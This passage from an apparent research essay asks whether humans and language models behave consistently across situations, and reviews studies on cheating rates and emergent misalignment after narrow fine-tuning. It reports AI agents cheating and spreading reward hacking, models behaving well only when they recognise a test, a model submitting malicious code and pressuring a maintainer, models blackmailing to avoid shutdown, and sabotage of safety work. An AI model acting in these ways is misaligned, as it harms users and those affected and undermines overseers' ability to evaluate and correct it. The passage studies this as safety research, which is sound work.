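In the rows for both attitudes and choice tasks, measurement error accounts for some of the disagreement, but most of it remains after correcting for that error. Frey and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they corrected every pair of measures separately.

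Of the two estimates for pairs of choice tasks, .80 would mean that the tasks measure nearly the same thing but very unreliably, while .17 would mean that they measure different things. I would not put much weight on the .80, because the reliability used to correct it could plausibly be anywhere from .17 to .34, which would put the corrected correlation anywhere from an impossible 1.18 down to .59. This is why Frey and colleagues repeat the advice to correct only when both reliabilities are at least .7, and few choice tasks come near that. Their own .17 is more likely to be too high than too low. They based it on scores taken six months apart, so any real change in people's preferences over those months counts as error and inflates the correction.

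Still, the difference may be partly real. The surveys that Bagaïni and colleagues pooled mostly used choices about investments, gambles and insurance, which are fairly alike. Frey and colleagues used more varied tasks, including ones with balloons and cards and a driving test. Among these, only several kinds of lottery had an appreciable factor in common.

Measurement error cannot explain why the balloon task fails to predict other measures of risk-taking. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing 20 Years of Evidence on the Balloon Analogue Risk Task* pools 220 studies with 51,932 participants. People's scores on the task correlate at .54 when they repeat it, so it measures something about them. But its average correlation with other measures of risk-taking is .00, and correcting for measurement error leaves a correlation of zero unchanged.

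Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. It should account for much more if measurement error were the main reason measures disagree. Whether the two measures concerned the same area of life accounted for 11% of the variation, and whether they were of the same kind accounted for 7.5%.

The other result comes from Cross-Centaur. For trade-off tasks, a record from the same task reduced the model's error by .130. A record from another task in the same family reduced it by more than half that amount, and one from a different family hardly reduced it at all, even though a record from the same task contains just as much random error as the others. The comparison is not exact, because the three figures cover somewhat different mixtures of choices. Eckstein and colleagues made a similar check by simulating people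 whose parameters were identical in all three tasks, then fitting the simulated choices in the usual way. In most comparisons, real people's parameters agreed significantly less across tasks than the simulated ones did.

Measurement error therefore explains much of why correlations between similar tasks are weak, and perhaps most of it in some surveys. It explains little of the drop in correlation from similar tasks to dissimilar ones. Situationists would have predicted this drop, and so would anyone who thinks that people have many separate values and that a task reveals only the few it involves.

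### Longer tasks and predictions made in advance

To find out whether the true correlation between choice tasks is nearer .17 or .80, researchers need more reliable tasks. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a task with a reliability of .46 would have to be about eleven times as long to reach .9, and one with a reliability of .25 would have to be 27 times as long. With reliabilities of .9, a true correlation of .17 would show up as about .15 and one of .80 as .72, so researchers could tell them apart without correcting for unreliability. They should spread the extra trials over several weeks, so that one bad day doesn't affect all of a person's choices.

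Studies should vary the format of the tasks separately from the values they involve. Some pairs of tasks could present the same gamble as a lottery and as an insurance policy, and others could use the same worksheet for decisions about risk and about generosity. This would show whether people's insurance choices at Alcoa were consistent because they reflected the same preference or because they were presented in the same format.

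Correlations between tasks would not be enough to answer this question, because one reward function can produce different behaviour in different tasks. Researchers should infer each person's reward from one task, ask separately what the person believes about the odds, and estimate decision noise separately for each task from practice choices that don't involve risk. They should then record a prediction of the person's first choices in another task before seeing them, and compare it with four others: one from the group average, one from a different person's reward, one from the person's earlier choices in that task, and one for simulated people who do have a single reward.

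If people's own rewards predicted their choices almost as well as the simulated people's rewards predicted theirs, even between tasks that look nothing alike, the rewards would have transferred, and noise in the tasks would explain much of the earlier failure. If people's own rewards predicted their choices hardly better than the group average did, while their earlier choices in the same task predicted their later ones well, people would have stable preferences that apply only within a task. The researchers could then test whether the differences between tasks follow a rule by using each person's pattern to predict their choices in a task that had been held back.

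## Do language models behave consistently across situations?

A language model retains nothing from earlier conversations unless someone supplies a record of them, so researchers can give it the same choice a thousand times without earlier trials affecting later ones. They can rarely do this with people, who usually remember previous trials. Temporal stability is therefore easy to measure in language models. Cross-situational consistency is harder to measure because researchers need many individuals to rank.

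### What counts as one individual?

Copies of a model share the same weights (the numbers set by training), so testing a thousand copies is more like asking one person a thousand times than asking a thousand people. Testing whether models keep the same rank order across situations therefore requires many distinct models, and few studies include more than 20. With six models, even a correlation of .8 between two situations falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A researcher would need about 85 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .3.

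Copies of a model can also differ from one another. A developer can start one conversation with a description of a cautious accountant and another with a description of a gambler. Even copies with identical instructions can reach different views as they reason. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models think through the same uncertain question five separate times, then sampled several probability estimates from each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a question came from differences between the lines of reasoning. So the "individual" might be a model, a model in a particular role or a single conversation, and a finding about one may not hold for the others.

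### Beliefs that carry over

Some of the best evidence for consistency comes from the main experiment in the same paper. Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, the models answered 16 questions, some about how likely something was and others calling for a decision. Smolin and Wilder then checked whether a single number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could account for all the answers.

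Many of the decisions came in three wordings that should lead to the same choice. For example, a prompt might tell the model to act if the probability is above 20%, or that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or that acting is a bet that wins four points or loses one. Their formula for the probability of acting is

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{act}) = \alpha + \beta\,[\operatorname{logit}(z) - \operatorname{logit}(\tau)]$$

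where $z$ is the belief, $\tau$ is the threshold that the wording implies, and the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with the gap between belief and threshold in place of a difference in value. If $\alpha$ is 0, $\beta$ is 5 and the model's belief is 25%, it acts 81% of the time when the threshold is 20% but only 12% of the time when it is 33%.

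Smolin and Wilder estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from some wordings and settings and used them to predict decisions in others. For the most capable models, the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 80% of the variation (an R² of .6 to .8), even when both the wording and the setting were new. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Prediction was somewhat easier because Smolin and Wilder took the belief about each patient from the model's other answers about that patient.

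However, this result is about beliefs, not values. The researchers supplied the payoffs, and the model could apply them perfectly without caring about kidney disease. Someone who wants to know whether a model will cheat has to infer what it values. The result still helps with this, because unknown beliefs are one of the main obstacles to inferring a reward. For the best models, asking for a probability gave more than 90% of the predictive performance of using all the other answers.

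### Coherent preferences that don't motivate

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues found that a model's choices between pairs of outcomes fit a coherent ranking, as if the model had a utility function. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman repeated the test with seven models, using outcomes that included policies and numbers of lives saved in different countries. A ranking fitted to some of a model's choices predicted 94% of its other choices.

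All those choices had the same format, so Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the rankings affected anything else. They asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, taken from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. A panel of other models compared the two entries without knowing which was which. The researchers also tried other changes to the prompt:

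| Change to the prompt | Share of comparisons won by the entry with the change |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61% |
| An added plea to do well | 77% |
| A harmful outcome instead of no stated outcome | 41% |

The models' own rankings made no detectable difference to their work. There was room to improve, since the plea made the work better. The models may not have treated the sponsor as real, but the harmful outcomes involved the same sort of story and did make the work worse. Zhou and Ackerman had picked those outcomes because most models had probably learned to avoid them, so the models did respond to consequences, but not according to their individual rankings.

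Values can show in behaviour other than effort. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, while effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Preferences measured by choices may therefore predict other choices better than they predict how hard a model works.

### From one game to another

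*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) comes closest to a full test of reward transfer in language models. Three models played three games with a scripted partner. In one, players could contribute to a fund that benefited the pair more than the contributor. In another, they risked a loss if their combined contributions were too small. In the third, they drew on a shared resource that could collapse. The prompt disclosed the partner's rule, so the researchers didn't have to guess what the model expected the partner to do.

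Abels and colleagues gave the model's reward the following form, leaving out a constant that only sets the scale:

$$U = \theta_m\,[(1-\theta_a)X + \theta_a Y] - \theta_{eq}\,|X - Y| + \theta_{env}E$$

$X$ is the model's money, $Y$ is the partner's and $E$ is the effect on the environment. The weights represent how much the model cares about money, what share of that concern is for the partner, how much it dislikes inequality and how much it cares about the environment. The researchers also estimated how the model fell short of the best play, such as by looking only one step ahead or repeating its last move. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this part the planner, and the researchers had to assume its general form.

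What Abels and colleagues inferred from one game helped predict choices in the others. They also inferred preferences from 15 choice tests, ten established and five of their own design, in which the models did things like dividing money or paying to cut emissions. These preferences did not consistently predict play in the games. The three games look rather alike, since in each one two players repeatedly pick a number from 0 to 10. So the results fit May's rule about common elements, though they also fit the idea that a reward carries over between games.

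The models were usually also playing a character, such as someone who cares only about the environment. Each character's description was the same in every game, so some of the preferences that transferred may have come from the prompt and not from the model. But the models also played these characters in the choice tests, so giving a model the same written priorities was evidently not enough to make it apply them the same way everywhere.

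### How much of the pattern belongs to the model?

A model's behaviour may vary in an orderly way because of something about that model, or because the situations affect all models alike. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, separated these possibilities using nine evaluations. These measured behaviours including how often models dropped a correct answer when a user objected, cheated on an exam for points, lied under pressure, or broke an airline's rules for an insistent customer. The study tested nine models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 12 entries.

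Each evaluation had several conditions, such as different exam subjects. Blandfort and Pawar tried to predict in which conditions a given model would show the behaviour most often. These are the average correlations between the predicted and measured rates:

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | .04 |
| The model's behaviour in newly written stand-in scenarios | .14 |
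| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | .24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, given the same questions | .28 |
| The other models' average behaviour in the same conditions | .53 |

(These correlations are across conditions within one model, so the .14 is not comparable with the .13 at Carleton, which was across students.)

Watching *other* models in the actual conditions predicted a model's behaviour far better than watching that model in stand-in scenarios. A situationist would have expected this. But the low figure for the stand-ins doesn't prove that the models were inconsistent, because the stand-ins may have been poor copies. For cheating on the exam, the other models' average correlated at .89 with a model's behaviour, while the stand-ins correlated at −.15. Behaviour that regular should be easy to predict from any scenario that shares the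 features that matter, so these stand-ins probably lacked them. Showing the exact test questions to the model that wrote the scenarios didn't help. The stand-ins did much better, at .56, in one evaluation that gave models opportunities to blackmail people or leak secrets. An evaluator can't assume that behaviour in a plausible scenario will predict behaviour in the one of interest.

To estimate how much of the pattern was specific to each model, Blandfort and Pawar used

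$$\text{model-specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and $c$ is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If $r$ is .6 and $c$ is .9, the share is about .56. The actual shares ranged from about .04 for factual knowledge and .10 for cheating on the exam to about .97 for the airline evaluations. The last figure is rough, because the final test of those evaluations had only seven conditions.

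A low share means that situations raise and lower the behaviour in much the same way for every model, though some models may still behave better than others overall. The invented agents A, B and C would have a share of zero because supervision changes their cheating by the same amounts, even though C always cheats more than A. A high share indicates a person-by-situation interaction, like the distinctive reactions of the children at the summer camp. The share doesn't show whether a model's distinctive pattern would help predict its behaviour in a new *kind* of situation.

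*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports a situational effect that models share. The models chose whether to buy a premium product after cues that framed the purchase as either pleasurable or practical. With pleasurable cues, the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product. Calling the purchase a special treat had the largest effect, and paying with a gift card had the smallest. The effect went in the same direction for nearly every combination of model and cue, so someone could probably predict it for a new model without testing that model first.

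### Asking models about themselves

Questionnaires gave more stable results than choice tasks in the studies of human risk-taking, and they cost much less than watching a model work. But models' descriptions of themselves seem to describe mostly AI assistants in general. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, a model's predictions about itself correlated at .27 with its own behaviour and at .25 with other models' behaviour. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. Models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general.

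Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, suspected that earlier questionnaires had been too broad. They asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions for a specific task, then gave them the task, either in the same conversation or in a new one. The tasks measured how well a model's confidence matched its knowledge (honesty), how much risk it took in a card game, whether it gave in to social pressure (sycophancy), and whether it associated social groups with stereotypes (implicit bias). These correlations are across 54 combinations of settings and prompts for each model:

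| Behaviour | Questionnaire and behaviour, same conversation | Questionnaire and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in the two kinds of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

The last column compares sycophancy in a conversation that included the questionnaire with sycophancy in one that did not. These are different situations, so the column doesn't measure stability over time or show that sycophancy varies randomly between conversations. For one model, Qwen 235B, the correlation was −.96, so the questionnaire almost exactly reversed the pattern. Kocielnik and colleagues explain that a model asked to evaluate a policy tends to adopt it, which means that asking the question changed the behaviour they wanted to predict.

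The questionnaire had almost no effect on implicit bias, which the paper attributes to training. But the models showed more implicit bias under the settings in which they expressed a stronger intention to avoid it. A questionnaire on the five broad personality traits predicted essentially nothing about the models' behaviour in any of the tasks. Giving the models characters to play made their answers more consistent between conversations, but those answers didn't predict their behaviour any better.

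Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBENCH*, tested how stable models' answers to a personality questionnaire are. Under neutral conditions, several older models gave very similar answers each time. After a prompt about a divorce, GPT-4o-mini scored about 10 points lower on extraversion and 12 points higher on neuroticism, on a scale with a maximum of 60. Some of the paper's summary figures are hard to reconcile with the changes described in its text, so I wouldn't rely on their exact size. A model told that it has just been through a divorce may also simply be answering as a divorced person would, which would show that it can follow a story but would be little evidence of whether its own conduct is stable.

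### Habits and assigned characters

Models are easier to tell apart by their working habits than by their descriptions of themselves. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, and recorded 23 habits, including whether a model asked questions before starting, stated its assumptions, or searched the web. They built one profile of each model from half of the tasks and another from the rest. A profile's closest match in the other half came from the same model 90% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. When they built a profile from only a tenth of the tasks, it still matched the correct model 80% of the time.

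This is strong evidence for broad traits in the sense their defenders now favour, since each profile averages behaviour over many different tasks. It doesn't show that a model does the same thing in every task. The habits also concern working style, where models have a lot of freedom, and honesty may not be as distinctive. The models again described their own behaviour poorly. They identified their most common behaviour for about half of the habits, when random answers would have been right a third of the time.

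In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) compared about 9,000 attempts at programming tasks by six older agents. They trained a program to predict success from features such as the number of steps and errors, then described each attempt by how much each feature contributed to the prediction. On this measure, three agents based on Llama models had similarities of .31 to .35 between attempts at the same task, but only .07 to .09 between attempts at different tasks. Mischel and Peake found a similar drop among their students. Three agents based on Claude and GPT models had similarities above .75 across tasks. But when Banerjee and Raichura compared the features directly, all six agents fell between .28 and .54, and the gap between the two groups disappeared. Whether an agent appears consistent can therefore depend heavily on how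 the researcher describes its behaviour.

Much of the research on "personality" in language models studies assigned personalities. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) used the same personality prompts in small talk, a negotiation, a group decision and a conversation with someone in distress. Models told to be high on a trait mostly came across as higher on it than models told to be low, but the gap was smaller in the negotiation and the conversation with the distressed person. The models therefore showed relative but not absolute consistency. Because the prompt was present throughout, the result mainly shows that models follow such instructions in different settings.

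Other researchers look for personality inside the model. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) found features in a small model related to each of the five broad personality traits. Turning a feature up or down shifted the model's advice in the expected direction across many everyday situations. A single feature can therefore influence behaviour in very different settings, but the experiment doesn't show how steady these features are when nobody adjusts them.

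*Beyond Static Personas* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports something closer to an if-then pattern. In two small models, the neurons that responded to personality prompts differed by topic, while questions on the same topic produced similar activity. Two problems weaken this evidence. The researchers displayed the similarity with a method that searches for the directions that best separate labelled groups, which tends to make the groups look distinct. Questions about different topics also use different words, which would change a model's internal activity even if it had nothing like a personality.

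### Cheating in 25 scenarios

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A model that cheats in 8% of runs on average could cheat in 8% of runs in every scenario, or it could always cheat in two scenarios and never in the other 23. The difference matters a lot to someone who plans to use the model in one particular way.

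Even so, the averages limit how often the order of two models can reverse between scenarios. If every scenario had the same number of runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating rates add up to 15.7 across the 25 scenarios (25 × .628), and Astra's add up to 0.2. Flash's rate can't exceed 1 in any scenario, so it must have cheated more often than Astra in at least 16 of them. This reasoning establishes almost nothing about the models near the top. Fable must have cheated more often than Astra in at least one scenario, but Astra could have cheated more often than Fable in some of the others. The ranking is therefore informative about large differences between models, but small differences could easily reverse in a new scenario.

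All these averages also depend on how other agents around the agent behave. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

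An agent's clean record from working alone is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a team where somebody has cheated. Few situational effects in human studies are this large. The cheating also carried over to new tasks, which a simple version of situationism wouldn't predict, although the agents may have taken the earlier cheating as evidence of what was acceptable there. Because the 20,000 agents were copies of six models, the experiments are much better evidence about the effect of teammates than about how much models differ in resisting it.

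### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave one way when it classifies a task as a test and another way when it classifies it as real work. This would be an if-then pattern, and a particularly awkward one for evaluators, who will see only the test behaviour if the model recognises all their tests. The model's values needn't differ between the two cases, since classifying a task as a test can affect behaviour in the same way as estimating that the risk of getting caught is high.

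Suppose a model never cheats when it recognises a test but otherwise cheats on 10% of tasks. If it recognises 90% of an evaluation's tasks as tests, it will cheat on 1% of the evaluation's tasks but on 10% of its users' tasks. Adding more tasks of the same kind to the evaluation would make the 1% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 10%.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never took the harmful action in the blackmail and leaking scenarios, in 24 conditions with 20 runs each. Zero cases in 480 runs would normally put the rate below about 0.6%. But the scenarios were public, and Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their methods can't detect whether a model recognised a test. The result could therefore reflect good dispositions, test recognition or both.

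An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it is to separate the two. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. In a follow-up described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but the attack rate did not fall. So a belief that nobody real was involved apparently doesn't fully explain the attacks, unless the model disbelieved what the institute told it. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so here too its stated values failed to predict its behaviour.

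Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and more often said they were being tested. Their values may have improved, or they may have become better at spotting tests. Since both changes came together, we can't tell from the lower attack rate how much of the improvement would remain in real use.

### A test that could tell the four views apart

Researchers would need to test as many distinct models as possible, preferably several dozen, on the same set of scenarios. The scenarios should leave the models enough freedom to behave differently from one another, and should vary in a few features, such as whether someone is monitoring the model, how much it gains by cheating, and whether a teammate has cheated. Researchers should run every scenario many times with each model, starting a new conversation each time, and analyse the runs in two separate batches to distinguish the model's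 stable pattern from noise.

They should then hold back a whole type of scenario, such as managing a company's accounts, and record competing forecasts of each model's behaviour before running it:

| Forecast for a model in the new type of scenario | View that it represents |
|---|---|
| The other models' average in that type of scenario | Behaviour depends mostly on the situation |
| That average, adjusted for how much this model cheats in general | Broad traits show in averages |
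| That average, adjusted for how this model has responded to each feature elsewhere | Models have stable if-then patterns |
| Choices calculated from one inferred reward and the model's beliefs about the new situation | Inferred rewards carry over |

The comparison would show how much each kind of information about a model improves on a forecast based only on other models' behaviour. If adjusting for the model's general level of cheating improved the forecasts and adding its responses to particular features did not improve them further, broad traits would be enough. If no forecast beat the other models' average, evaluators should spend their time sampling situations instead of profiling models. A reward would be worth including only if it predicted behaviour that the simpler forecasts missed.

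The researchers would have to measure test recognition separately. Asking the model during the task might change its behaviour, as the questionnaires did, so they could show the task to a fresh copy of the model and ask how likely the task is to be a test. They could then compare otherwise similar tasks that differ in how realistic they look. In the example above, a model that recognised half of the tasks as tests would cheat on 5% of them, compared with 1% when it recognised 90%. Extending a straight line through those two results gives 10% for tasks that it never recognises. The researchers should check that estimate against records of real use, because realistic tasks may differ from artificial ones in other ways that affect the model's behaviour.

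## Do values learned in narrow training spread to other situations?

Hartshorne and May's correlations can't show whether teaching children to be honest in class makes them more honest elsewhere, because the correlations only compare children who already differ. AI researchers can test the effects of training a model directly, by training it to behave differently in one kind of task and then checking what else has changed.

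### Goals, contexts and characters

On one account, training gives a system a goal, which it then pursues in every situation. An agent that has learned to want points would cheat wherever cheating earns points and work honestly where it doesn't. Reward inference assumes this account.

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory treats values as influences on decisions, activated by particular contexts. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke. Many such moments build up an influence, or shard, that affects what the person does around friends. Several shards can be active at once and favour different plans.

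On the third account, training changes which character a language model plays. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) note that a model first learns to predict text by and about a huge range of people, real and fictional. Developers then train it to produce the lines of one character, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. If the Assistant puts a security flaw in someone's program, it is probably careless or malicious, and a malicious character would behave badly elsewhere too.

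Such evidence could add up quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the model initially gives a weight of 99% to a conscientious Assistant and 1% to a malicious one. The conscientious one accidentally leaves a flaw in 2% of its programs, and the malicious one puts a flaw in 60%. One flawed program multiplies the odds of malice by 30, which raises the malicious character's weight to 23%. A second raises it to 90%. But if the user had asked for a flawed program, both characters would have supplied one, and the weights would not change.

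This is only an analogy, because real training adjusts a network gradually. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains, and whether the underlying network might have aims of its own.

### A coin at the end of the level

The best-known evidence for the goal account comes from a simple video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to run from left to right past monsters and obstacles and pick up a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end.

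This is a case of goal misgeneralization. The training levels could not have prevented it, because two different rewards give every attempt the same score:

| Attempt | Reward for getting the coin | Reward for reaching the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|
| Training level, agent reaches the end | 10 | 10 |
| Training level, agent dies on the way | 0 | 0 |
| Test level, agent runs past the coin to the end | 0 | 10 |

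More training levels of the same kind would not have helped, just as watching the agent in the corridor for longer would not distinguish its goal from its habit. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels did help. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that even varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough. Agents trained that way went for the coin wherever it was, including places where they had never encountered one.

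A similar remedy worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in the top right corner. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a small region around the corner, the agents still relied on location. They stopped only when the region was quite large. So a slightly wrong goal can persist despite training that contradicts it.

To test whether these agents had goals at all, Langosco and colleagues propose comparing the probability of an agent's path if it is pursuing some goal with the probability of that path if it is following a fixed rule. In a small grid, this test gave a 99.99% probability that an agent heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and a 7% probability for an agent that had memorised a route and got lost.

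It is hard to say which part of the CoinRun agent's network contained its goal. One part chose the moves, and another estimated how good each position was. The estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, but when the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times. The part that chose the moves had learned "go right" and the other had learned something closer to "get to the wall", so neither had learned to value the coin.

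### From insecure code to bank robbery

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 programming requests, answered with code that contained security flaws nobody had asked for or been told about. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment.

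In two control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the broad change.

The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers less often than the examples suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards for their interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions that they had registered in advance.

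Other kinds of bad training have the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model trained on wrong car advice listed robbing a bank first. The researchers also found the effect when they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. A reward carries far less information than a written example, so they suspect it brought out something already present in the model.

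To find out what that was, they compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a feature they associate with toxic characters. Turning it up in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and turning it down in the fine-tuned models suppressed the misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did the same in four open models and produced misalignment rates up to 62%. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

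*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the relevant pattern of activity before any bad fine-tuning, which suggests that such features don't only describe a model that has already gone wrong. This is good evidence that the character exists in advance, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning changes nothing else.

### Which models does it happen to?

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment from insecure code in GPT-4o, then tried 12 open models. They trained each model twice with different random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect both times. Three more showed it once. Across all 13 models, size correlated with the strength of the effect at .67.

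They also found that the broad misalignment came late. By step 8 of 40, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of what it would learn about writing insecure code, but it showed no detectable broad misalignment. This timing does not fit easily with a simple version of the character account, in which the first few examples should shift the character most because they are the most surprising. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment generally grew as a model fitted its training data more closely. Changing the learning schedule did not produce a model that fitted the data equally well and was clearly better behaved. A model can apparently keep learning from insecure code after its measured skill has levelled off.

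The relation with size may not hold generally. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear link to size. The choice of dataset also matters a lot. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B gave no misaligned answers after training on insecure code, but about 42% of its answers were misaligned after training on bad medical advice.

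Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such results. Its models also recovered very quickly at first, but most of this recovery depended on the lengths of the responses in the training data. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. They conclude that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied.

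### Fishing trips and Python strings

A model that passes the usual questions after harmless training may still misbehave when something in the prompt resembles the bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user said they were bored on a road trip.

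They found the same pattern with insecure code. In most of these tests, the prompt resembling the training data asked the model to write its answer as a Python string. In the last row, it described the request as material for a class:

| Model and training | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Prompt resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
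| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless chats | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |

The result in the last row revises the finding from one of Betley and colleagues' controls, though the same training had almost no such effect on GPT-4o. The third row is more encouraging. Harmless training after the insecure code removed nearly all the misbehaviour, even with the cue, while mixing harmless data with the insecure code mostly hid the misbehaviour.

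Researchers can also build in a cue on purpose. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 6,000 requests that contained an odd string of characters and were answered with insecure programs, and 6,000 requests that lacked the string and were answered with secure ones. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions only when the prompt included the string.

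### Safety training that covered only chat

Developers are unlikely to train a model on insecure code deliberately, but they may reward it for exploiting flaws in the grading to get a high score, which is called reward hacking. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about such hacks and then trained it on tasks where they worked. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that at about the time the model learned to hack, it also began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety work.

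MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model ordinary safety training on chat conversations. It behaved well in chat but kept misbehaving in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and acts on its own. The agent that behaved well in a hundred supervised tasks could have been trained in a similar way, if its developers had rewarded good conduct only under supervision.

This result may depend on the details of the training. Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks and found no broad misalignment, although deception and sabotage of oversight increased.

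Anthropic had a related problem with its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat. They think the model fell back on what it had learned from stories about AI when it faced an unfamiliar agentic scenario. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that the safety training had become tied to the Claude character.

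### Changing what an example implies

If bad behaviour learned from training examples spreads to other situations because the examples suggest a bad character, then giving a different explanation for the behaviour should limit the spread. Inoculation prompting uses this idea. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove it when they use the model.

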